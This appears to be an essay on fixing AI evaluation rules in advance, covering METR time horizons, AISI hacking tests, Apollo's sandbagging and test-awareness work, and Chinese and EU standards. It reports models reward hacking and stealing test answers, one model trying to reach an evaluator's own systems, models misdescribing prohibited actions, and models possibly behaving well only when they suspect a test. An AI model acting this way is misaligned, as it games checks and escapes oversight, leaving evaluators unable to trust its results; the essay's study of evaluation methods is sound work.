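The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further and let reliability thresholds inform deployment decisions. They ran each task five times on 14 leading models and found that an agent often succeeds on one run and fails on another under identical conditions, so the decision rule should specify the number of runs.

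### Changes written down before the results

In an adaptive clinical trial, medical researchers can change the test while it is running, but they write down beforehand which features they may change, when, and on what evidence. They might stop early because a drug is clearly working, recruit more patients, or drop a dose that does nothing. The US Food and Drug Administration published guidance on adaptive drug trials in 2019.

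The researchers also have to allow for the extra chances of error. If they check the results five times at equal intervals and declare success whenever a test passes at the usual 5% level, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of passing at least once. Requiring a level of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%. They can calculate this only because they specified the checks in advance.

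The hacking test could have a similar rule. Suppose the plan states that if the model solves between 16 and 24 of the 40 tasks, the evaluators will run 40 more and apply the 50% threshold to all 80. A model with a true solve rate of 55%, which ought to trigger stronger safeguards, would fall short of the threshold about 21% of the time with no extension and about 16% of the time with the planned one. If the developer could instead request the same 40 extra tasks only when the first score had reached the threshold, the model would fall short about 27% of the time, because the developer would get a second chance only when it disliked the result.

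The FDA applies the same idea to products that change after approval. AI software in a medical device may need retraining, and a new review for every update would be slow. Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan has three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications.
- A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the performance they must reach.
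- An assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, a plan for stroke-detection software might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if the software still finds at least a stated share of strokes in a reserved set of scans. The plan would not normally cover a different use for the software.

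Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate state the conditions it relies on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model, and define which changes are material. After a material change, auditors would flag or downgrade the certificate until they had reviewed the change, but they would not necessarily cancel it. Other certificates could have a time limit. If the developer in the hacking example gave its model a new tool for scanning networks, readers would learn that the score of 18 out of 40 might no longer apply.

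Such a rule depends on how it defines a material change, and Brundage and colleagues say that there is no agreed definition for AI. Developers update their systems far more often than manufacturers in other regulated industries do, and small changes, such as relaxing a filter, can have large effects. If the definition is too broad, nearly every certificate will be under review. A list of permitted changes, like the FDA's, could prevent this, but someone would have to show that each permitted change did not increase the risk in question.

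Government auditors in the United States have more freedom in performance audits, which might examine, for example, whether an agency is running a benefits programme effectively. Under the Government Accountability Office's *Government Auditing Standards*, usually called the Yellow Book, planning continues throughout the audit. Auditors may therefore adjust the objectives, scope and methods as they learn more, except where a law has fixed the objectives, and they do not need a list of permitted changes.

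Auditors need suitable criteria for their objectives, a written plan that they update after significant changes, and a report that explains the objectives, scope and methods. This is probably the closest existing model for open-ended work on a new AI system, because it lets auditors follow a lead and still report formal findings. It has no safeguard against choosing a statistical test after seeing the data. Combining an adjustable scope with registered tests, as Brundage and colleagues do, would add one.

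### Who decides that a change is permitted

These systems differ in who makes the decision. In many adaptive trials, an independent committee sees the interim results while the company and most of the researchers do not. For medical devices, the regulator authorises the plan before the manufacturer makes any change under it. In performance audits, the auditors decide, and the audited agency can comment on the draft report but cannot rewrite it.

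AI evaluators usually have no such committee or regulator. A developer that rules on changes can approve the ones that help it, and evaluators who rule on them may still worry about losing access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues would give companies set opportunities to correct errors and respond to draft conclusions, and would send remaining disputes to arbitration. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, though they accept that an oversight body may take time to build. They warn that rigid standards can turn audits into box-ticking, and that flexible ones let companies shop for a favourable opinion.

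Evaluators can decide blind on changes to a test, as Active Site's researchers did in their biology trial. Someone outside the testing team could rule on a proposed change after hearing the reason for it but not its effect on the score. This works for a faulty task or a crashed machine, but less well for elicitation, where the reason for a change is often that the score seemed too low.

Evaluators also cannot tell from a fixed threshold whether they have tried hard enough to find a strong set-up. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers list the assumptions behind an evaluation, including adequate elicitation, and that outside experts review the justification for each. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify the elicitation assumption when the danger is misuse by people, especially if they, unlike the public, can retrain the model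 and work without its safeguards. They see no clear way to justify it when the danger is a model acting on its own, because the model might deliberately underperform. They would let regulators halt development if the justification is inadequate. Under this proposal, a low score would count in the developer's favour only if experts agreed that the elicitation was good enough.

The decision rule must also allow for a serious finding that the fixed test did not measure, such as the switched-off monitoring. The plan could specify that certain types of demonstrated behaviour, such as disabling security controls without being asked, will delay the release whatever the score. It could also require a written response to any other finding that a named reviewer considers serious. Nobody would have to predict the specific finding, but the reviewer's judgement would become part of the rule.

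### Two stages before a release

A mixed evaluation takes longer than either kind alone, and evaluators often have very little time. Brundage and colleagues expect even an AAL-1 audit to last a few weeks. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model, which is hardly enough time for a team to explore the model, choose and register a set-up, run the final test and write a report.

Much of the work does not require the model, however, so evaluators can write the decision rule, build the tasks and divide them into sets weeks before they get access to it. AAL-1 also includes access to several versions of the system, so if a developer shared an early version, the evaluators could explore it and save the release candidate for the final test. The best set-up for the early version may not suit the later one, though real improvements may carry over better than the false results that Thomas and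 colleagues tested.

If there is no early version to work with, the evaluators could instead run the reserved tasks first, using a set-up registered before the model arrived, and spend the remaining days probing. AISI's pilot system similarly puts automated tests before manual work, and the French institute recommends starting with light tests to see whether there are signs that justify going deeper. But with this order, the score will probably understate what the model can do, because nobody has adapted the set-up to it. A score above the threshold would still trigger the safeguards, but one below it would be weak evidence of safety. If probing then found a much better set-up, the evaluators would need a second batch of reserved tasks to measure the difference.

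The developer could also release the model with the tighter safeguards and relax them only after the second stage. A short deadline would then leave customers with a more restricted model for a few weeks, so the developer would have a reason to give evaluators access sooner.

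## Can procedures and scoring rules be fixed before a new model is met?

Even an evaluation with a separate exploratory stage depends on rules written before testing begins. Four evaluations published in 2026 suggest that evaluators can write more of these rules in advance than the argument for free exploration implies. In each one, the evaluators either changed a method or an interpretation after testing began, or would have misled readers if they had kept to a simpler plan.

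Evaluators can easily write a rule that covers an event they could not have foreseen. Nobody could have predicted which trick a particular model would use to steal test answers, but a plan can state that stolen answers do not count. Hindsight makes such rules look more obvious than they were. The claim that evaluators could have written a rule is better supported if they had already written it, or at least described the problem, before the model arrived.

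### Successes won by exploiting the scoring

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and uses the average time of those who succeed as each task's length, though for some tasks it has to rely on estimates. The model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success on a task of any length. If a person needs time *t*, the log of the model's odds of success is *b* × (log *h* − log *t*), where *b* reflects how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance on a task that takes a person two hours, not that the model works for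 two hours.

In April 2026 METR published an estimate of the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the first analysis gave roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, or getting credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards at ten hours would have had to introduce them under the first estimate but not the second. Whether those successes count also determines whether GPT-5.4's estimate is above or below that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts at roughly 11 hours.

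METR's revision for GPT-5.4 probably applied an existing rule rather than changing its method. In January, METR had already removed or repaired tasks that were easy to reward-hack. In its June report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) described marking cheating attempts as failures as its "standard methodology". It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

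The wording of the rule still matters, because "Successes that exploit the scorer do not count" could mean that evaluators mark those runs as failures or discard them. Suppose the model in the invented hacking test solves 18 of the 40 tasks without cheating and steals the secret file from the testing software on five others. The table compares the possible treatments with METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

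| Treatment of cheating runs | Invented hacking test | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 18 of 40, or 45% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | 18 of 35, or 51% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 23 of 40, or 57.5% | Over 270 hours |

In the hacking test, discarding the five runs would be enough to trigger stronger safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. METR's rule produced a number, but METR had to judge whether that number was useful. A plan could have covered part of that judgement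 too, for example by requiring METR to withhold the estimate if reasonable ways of treating cheating gave results that differed by more than a factor of two.

METR also had to decide which runs counted as cheating. It flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them, though some runs will be hard to classify. AISI tested five models on hacking tasks and found that all of them sometimes cheated. When asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They often described a prohibited action as permitted, so a model's own account is little help to reviewers.

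AISI's figures also show that evaluators should expect to need such a rule. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and the lowest rate was 7.8%, for Claude Mythos Preview. These are lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. At 14.1%, the chance of no cheating in 40 independent runs is about 0.2% (0.859^40). The newest models may cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan measured rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Gray Swan used different tests, so its rates are not directly comparable with AISI's. But even a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about a 27% chance of cheating at least once in 40 runs.

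Evaluators usually mark cheating as failure, but this is not always the cautious choice. In a test of dangerous capabilities, it lowers the score and makes the model look safer. Some of the cheating that AISI found consisted of attacks on systems outside the intended target, including the one hosting the model. Such attacks may demonstrate the hacking ability that the test is meant to detect. The plan could exclude these runs from the main score and require evaluators to report them separately as evidence of ability.

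### A budget that stops the model too early

In AISI's case, a fixed procedure could have misled readers even if nobody had cheated. The institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. The Decoder describes one in which the model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The evaluators set a budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

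OpenAI cites AISI's finding that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget tested. If that is a proportional gain, a model that completed 10 of the 32 steps on the smaller budget could complete about 16 on the larger one. The 59% was the largest gain, so the typical one was presumably smaller. AISI varied the budget deliberately and, as far as its results indicate, did not change its plan midway. But an evaluator who had fixed the budget at 10 million tokens would have reported a much weaker attacker.

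Smaller gains can also change a decision. On a different set of hacking tasks, the AI Security Institute found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the invented hacking test, 8% would be about three tasks, enough to raise the score from 18 to 21 and cross the threshold.

Copying a token budget from last year's plan is particularly risky. AISI found that older models gained little from extra tokens, while newer ones continued to improve. Even if evaluators had carefully checked that 10 million tokens were enough for an older model, that budget could have been too small for its successor.

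Evaluators could avoid this by registering a rule for choosing the token budget instead of a fixed number. The plan for the hacking test could say that evaluators will keep doubling the budget until a doubling adds no more solved tasks. If they run out of money first, they report the score as a lower bound, which could still trigger the safeguards but could not show that the model was under the threshold. The Decoder's account of the institute's later work likewise describes a score as a minimum if testing stops while the score is still climbing.

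The curve may keep rising beyond the point where anyone can afford to continue testing. Evaluators could then stop at the most that a plausible attacker would spend. Estimating that amount takes judgement, but they can do it before they see the model. They should probably state the limit in money, since a limit in tokens would become less realistic if prices fell.

A fixed low token budget makes sense when the purpose is to compare models. The AI Security Institute keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons for hacking, and acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, success rates on the institute's tasks would be too high to calculate a horizon. Even with it, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks. The capped score is suitable for tracking progress between models, but a developer could not use it to show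 that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Evaluators therefore have to decide what claim the score will support before they can tell whether a fixed budget is suitable.

### Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test

Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 raised a different problem. The scores needed no correction, but their meaning became doubtful. Apollo was looking for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. It gave the model questions in a context suggesting that high scores might lead developers to delete some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 answered all the questions correctly in both variants of one test and scored 99.6% on another. An evaluator looking at the scores alone would conclude that the model had not sandbagged.

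Apollo also read GPT-5.5's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that 52% of the samples in the sandbagging condition showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the comparison condition. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it recognised the test, in which case it might behave differently when it believes the stakes are real.

The good score still has some value. Since GPT-5.5 got almost every answer right, it must also have been right in nearly all the samples where Apollo saw no signs that it suspected a test. The main remaining doubt is whether the model can suspect a test without writing anything about it.

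Evaluators knew about this problem well before they tested GPT-5.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) summarises a talk in which Apollo's chief executive described signs of test awareness rising from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they added it. Igor Ivanov noted on the forum LessWrong that Apollo cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong test awareness as a reason why it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

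Since suspecting a test tends to make models behave better, a rule could treat good and bad results differently. The plan could state that any sandbagging counts, whether or not the model suspected a test. If more than 10% of samples showed signs of suspicion, the evaluators would report a good score but draw no conclusion from it. Under this rule, GPT-5.5's result would be inconclusive. The 10% is arbitrary, but a cut-off chosen beforehand would at least help readers see whether evaluators treated two developers' models alike.

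Such a rule would still require someone to judge what counts as a moderate sign, and the model's reasoning may be hard to interpret. In one experiment, OpenAI's researchers found the reasoning so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. The rule could also fail completely if models stop writing down their suspicions, because a model that hid them would easily pass the 10% cut-off. GPT-5.6 Sol voiced less awareness than its predecessor, but Apollo, quoted by Forkast, cautioned that the model might be less aware or might only show it less.

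Apollo Research's *Scheming research* still reached an overall view, finding no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models used for comparison. This claim is more modest than saying the model does not scheme, and it probably fits the evidence better, although a comparison can also mislead if one model hides its awareness better than another.

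### A test suite that changed between models

METR changed its tasks as well as its scores. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its estimates. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It generally removed or changed tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. Because the best models were already solving most of the existing tasks, METR also wanted more long ones, and it increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of these 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

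METR moved to different testing software at the same time, so it re-tested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the harness. The estimates shifted as follows:

| Measure | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's time horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
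| Time horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Time for the best models' horizon to double, since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

Under a three-hour threshold, GPT-5 would have moved from below to above without any change to the model. The confidence intervals from both suites included three hours, however, so neither result was enough to place it confidently on one side. The trend also matters for planning. If the best model has a horizon of 5 hours, reaching 40 hours would take three doublings, or 495 days at the old rate and 393 at the new one. A developer would have over three months less to prepare safeguards for that point.

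To find out how much of the shift came from the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Two did significantly better in the old system, but the differences were small compared with the overall uncertainty. METR attributes most of the shift to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Readers can check much of this because METR published the old and new estimates together, along with the data.

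A rule could easily have required that re-testing. It could also have set out when to repair or remove a task, ideally leaving the decision to people who did not know how it would affect any model's score. Choosing new tasks by rule is harder. METR said the new tasks were probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty, a natural result of updating the pool without "rigid selection criteria". It said the update highlighted the importance of defining the tasks it wanted to measure performance on. Written criteria could specify the subject, source and mix of lengths, but someone would still have to judge whether a task was a fair example.

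The interpretation of results can change even when the tasks stay the same. METR fits its curve on the assumption that tasks become steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time humans take increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's curve also predicted results better. If METR had registered its formula, it could have reported the registered result and the improved one together, as the researchers in the biology trial did with their additional analysis.

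Ten months after Time Horizon 1.1, METR expanded its tests again. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and judged not useful in every case. A plan can specify who scores such work and whether they know which model produced it, but no formula can replace the scorers' judgement of whether the work is useful.

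### Which changes a rule could cover

The changes fall into three groups. In the first, two evaluators could follow a rule and do the same thing. In the second, a rule could identify the decision and limit it, but people would still have to use judgement. In the third, nobody could have planned the substance of the response.

| Group | Change | How it could affect a conclusion | What a plan could contain |
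|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Marking cheating runs as failures | GPT-5.4's horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 | The treatment for the main score, with the alternatives reported beside it |
| Rule | Raising the budget | Performance on the cyber range rose by up to 59% | A stopping rule based on gains or an attacker's resources |
| Rule | Re-testing after a new suite | GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% | Old and new estimates for every model that can still be tested |
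| Judgement | Deciding whether a run was cheating | Each re-scored task moves the hacking score by 2.5 percentage points | A definition, and reviewers who do not know the total score |
| Judgement | Interpreting good behaviour from a suspicious model | "No sandbagging" could become "inconclusive" | A level of suspicion above which good results do not reassure |
| Judgement | Choosing more tasks of a familiar kind | The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days | Selection criteria written before anyone runs a model on the tasks |
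| Unplanned | Testing an ability that the old suite missed | It could reveal a risk that no existing score reflects | A commitment to report new tests separately |
| Unplanned | Responding to an attack on the evaluator's own systems | The attack could matter more than the score | Who can halt the test, and whom they must tell |

The last row comes from AISI's hacking tests. The institute had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. One model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt might have worked if its infrastructure had been less secure. AISI could have written procedures for broken tasks and security alerts in advance, but it could hardly have anticipated what the evaluators would need to investigate next.

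Some of the sorting is debatable. The budget rule is mechanical only after someone has judged what a plausible attacker would spend. An evaluator could also move everything out of the third group with a rule such as "respond appropriately to surprises", but that rule would not limit anyone's choices.

Still, the rules in the first group cover some of the largest numerical changes. A model's newness is a weak excuse for not deciding in advance how to treat cheating or set a budget, though it is a better excuse for not knowing how to interpret a model that suspects it is being tested.

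Evaluators can also use an unexpected result from one model to set a rule for the next. When METR published an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. By June, METR could cite that limit as a reason to distrust the figure of over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How common such changes are

The four cases cannot show how often evaluators change a method or an interpretation after testing begins. They are prominent partly because something interesting happened in them. OpenAI used all four in one article to argue that reports should explain harnesses and validity checks, so it had reason to pick clear examples. If these were the only such cases, the rate would be 20% among 20 evaluations but 1% among 400.

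AISI's cheating rates give the share of runs in which a model cheated, which does not show how often evaluators changed their methods. An evaluator might change nothing after many such runs if its rules already covered them, or might change its scoring because of a single run.

Published reports also leave out much of the evaluation work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and none is about GPT-5.4. METR publishes a time horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it "can stand behind". This policy is sensible, but it could keep some of the evaluations with the most problems from being published. In May 2026 METR listed three recent models without a published horizon, including GPT-5.5, though limited staff time may be the reason.

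The direction of the changes is equally uncertain. Excluding reward hacks made GPT-5.4 look less capable, while a larger budget made models look more capable on the cyber range. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the estimates for several recent models and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4. Four cases chosen because they are interesting are not enough to establish whether such changes usually make models look safer.

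A better estimate would need a complete list of an evaluator's work over some period, including abandoned tests, with the original plan for each. Even then, if someone checked only 15 randomly chosen evaluations and found no changes, the true rate of changes could still be as high as about 18% (0.82^15 is roughly 5%). The check would also miss evaluations in which the method should have changed but nobody noticed.

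## Laws and standards that set test criteria in advance

Some regulators already expect developers to set criteria before they test. Their rules differ mainly in who writes the questions and who sets the pass mark. Chinese authorities have published numerical pass marks but let developers write the questions. EU law requires developers to set their own thresholds. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, both writes the questions and sets the pass mark.

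### China's 90% pass mark

China's detailed test for chatbots first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. The national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion.

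*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer of the 2024 draft, says the standard is a recommendation and is not legally binding. But developers need a licence to offer a generative AI service to the public, and the standard describes documents they must submit to get one, so it may be binding in practice.

The test looks for 31 types of risk. Seventeen concern political content and discrimination, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. The other 14 cover commercial violations, other people's rights, and accuracy in sensitive services such as medicine. The developer builds banks of questions and draws random samples from them:

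| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% safe | 100 |
| Safe answers, checked by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% safe | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

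The last two tests check for opposite failures, so a model that refused everything would pass the third and fail the fourth. Of these figures, only the 90% is in the main text of the national standard. The refusal rates and bank sizes are in an appendix "for reference". The 2024 document required the refusal rates but only recommended the bank sizes.

The 90% threshold applies to the whole sample, not to each type of risk, so a model can pass while failing badly on some risks. Suppose a developer builds the smallest permitted bank, with the minimum of 20 questions on each of the seven risks to other people's rights, such as harm to their health, defamation and invasion of privacy. Those 140 questions make up 7% of the bank. A model that answered all of them unsafely and everything else safely would score about 93% and pass. A model that failed every question on the eight political risks would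 not pass, because the bank must include at least 50 questions on each of them, or 20% of the bank in total.

The large sample reduces the role of luck. If a model gives 900 safe answers out of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%, far narrower than the interval of 31% to 60% for the invented hacking test. A model with a true rate of 89% would still pass one such check about 17% of the time. If the developer could draw five fresh samples and report the best, that chance would rise to about 60%. The 2024 document sets a minimum sample size but doesn't limit how many samples a developer can draw.

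It does require developers to explain departures from its rules. They mark each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and give reasons or evidence. A developer that used a different safety measure would mark the provision as "does not conform" but could submit proof that the measure worked equally well. One failed requirement changes the overall conclusion from "fully met" to "partially met". Three managers sign the report if the company did the assessment itself.

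Passing these tests does not guarantee a licence, because the authorities also run their own. Bit Wise reports that provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase, a technology company that helps others comply, recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions and showing a refusal rate of at least 97%. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes someone whose company failed the official test for reasons that were not very clear, then passed on the second try after "a bit of guessing and adjusting". That account predates the national standard, but it suggests that developers may be unable to read the criterion that decides whether they can launch.

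### Thresholds that European developers choose themselves

Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, is more general. It requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. High-risk systems include software for recruiting and monitoring employees. Developers may test at any time during development but must test before the system goes on the market.

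This is law, but it does not apply yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. The preamble to that law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies to assess compliance.

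A recruitment tool shows how much Article 9(8) leaves open. If 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone is right about 950 applicants, so it would meet a 95% accuracy threshold fixed a year in advance. A better metric would be the share of suitable applicants that the tool wrongly rejects. But lowering that share usually lets through more unsuitable people, so someone has to decide which mistake matters more. The developer also chooses the applicants for the test, and a tool that works well on last year's graduates may do worse on people returning from a career break.

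The word "probabilistic" also needs interpretation. If the developer allows the tool to reject up to 5% of suitable applicants and it rejects 10 out of 200, it meets the threshold exactly, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%. A stricter developer might require the whole interval to be below 5%. Both developers could reasonably describe their thresholds as probabilistic.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, systems built to that standard gain a legal presumption of conformity. Authorities would then start by assuming that the developer has met the requirements the standard covers.

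The standard closest to Article 9(8) is still a draft. The European standards bodies released it for comment in May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), and the German consultation runs until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The draft requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It includes a section on test plans and defines a plan as a written description of the objectives, means and schedule of testing. The definition comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the software testing standard that hundreds of testers asked ISO to withdraw in 2014.

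A quality management standard is further along. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. But the standard covers how a company organises its work, not the thresholds its systems have to meet.

The drafters have a fair reason for not giving numbers, since the same standard has to cover recruitment software and AI that controls critical infrastructure, and no single error rate would suit both. They could still have required developers to justify their thresholds to someone outside the company. Instead, many developers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, so the first outsider to question a threshold may be an authority investigating a complaint.

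### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with those rules. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and covers four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

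Developers that sign this chapter define their own criteria for accepting each risk. They normally describe tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not have reached at least one of them. Developers also leave a safety margin. In the hacking test, a developer that considered a 50% score dangerous and chose a margin of five percentage points would have to act at 45%, so the 18 solved tasks would trigger stronger safeguards.

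Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report before releasing a model, explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The regulator therefore gets both the criteria and the results, which an outside reader of a system card may not. However, the developer writes the criteria, so two companies could put the same ability in different risk tiers.

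The Code also doesn't specify how much access outside evaluators need. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it calls only for "appropriate" access. They propose three levels, ranging from one where evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers to one where they can examine the model's internal workings and train it further.

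A developer could set a demanding criterion months in advance and then pass only because the evaluators had too little access or time to find a failure. Apollo Research and Britain's AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

### Hidden prompts and grades in AILuminate

AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark, leaves developers much less choice. The first version, released in December 2024, has 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons split about 24,000 prompts equally between a practice set and a hidden set, and uses the hidden set for official grades. A group of AI models judges whether each answer breaks the written rules for its category.

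Most grades depend on a comparison with a reference system built from openly available models. Suppose the reference system gives unsafe answers to 2% of the 12,000 hidden prompts, or 240. Another system would then receive these grades:

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of answers unsafe | Fewer than 12 |
| Very good | Less than half as many as the reference | Fewer than 120 |
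| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than one and a half times the reference | Over 360 |
| Poor | More than three times the reference | Over 720 |

"Good" therefore means roughly as safe as the reference system, which may not be safe enough for a particular use. A system for children might need a much lower rate of unsafe answers than one for security researchers. The grade has no legal force, and the developer or its customer has to decide what grade to require.

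### Training for the test

Critics of fixed tests expect developers to train models for the tests, and the Chinese standard comes close to recommending this. Among other measures, it suggests that developers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then retest the model. The standard describes the bank for the 90% test separately, but its rules for building that bank do not require developers to keep the two banks apart.

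If the training and test questions overlap, a model's score could rise much more than its safety. Suppose a model answers 80% of new questions safely. If training corrects half of its failures on the test bank but doesn't change its answers to other questions, it will score 90% on the bank and pass, but still answer one new question in five unsafely.

There is some evidence that companies prepare specifically for the Chinese test. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that agencies in China coach chatbots for it, much as tutors prepare students for an exam. The report does not establish that the coaching helps only on the test. A model trained to refuse instructions for one crime may also become more likely to refuse instructions for others. Testing the model on questions that nobody used in training would show whether it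 has.

Bit Wise points out that the draft standard relies on simple questions and answers and does not require red-teaming, a gap that new questions would not fill. A model could pass and still answer a forbidden question when a user rephrases it as academic research. Bit Wise adds that tricks this simple do not work on commercial Chinese chatbots, partly because other software monitors conversations and often closes them after a refusal. But the question-bank test measures the model's output before any other processing. It could therefore understate the safety of the whole service as well as overstate the model's resistance to attack.

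### Stale questions and easy counts

Fixed questions can also go out of date, so China has developers update their question banks at least once a month. Bit Wise explains this as a way to keep up with changing censorship directives, but it would also help tests cover new slang or new types of fraud.

The monthly updates, however, do not change the list of 31 risk types, which does not explicitly include hacking or weapons development. The 2024 document told developers to watch for models that might deceive humans, copy themselves or help create biological weapons, but it set no test for these abilities. The draft national standard omitted that passage. The committee could have kept a risk on the list without a pass mark, to prompt exploratory work.

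The standard measures political content thoroughly, partly because a political question is easier to score than an ability such as self-replication, but probably also because the Chinese government cares a great deal about political content. Fixed criteria reflect the priorities of whoever writes them, so this example bears on who should write the criteria as much as on whether to fix them in advance.

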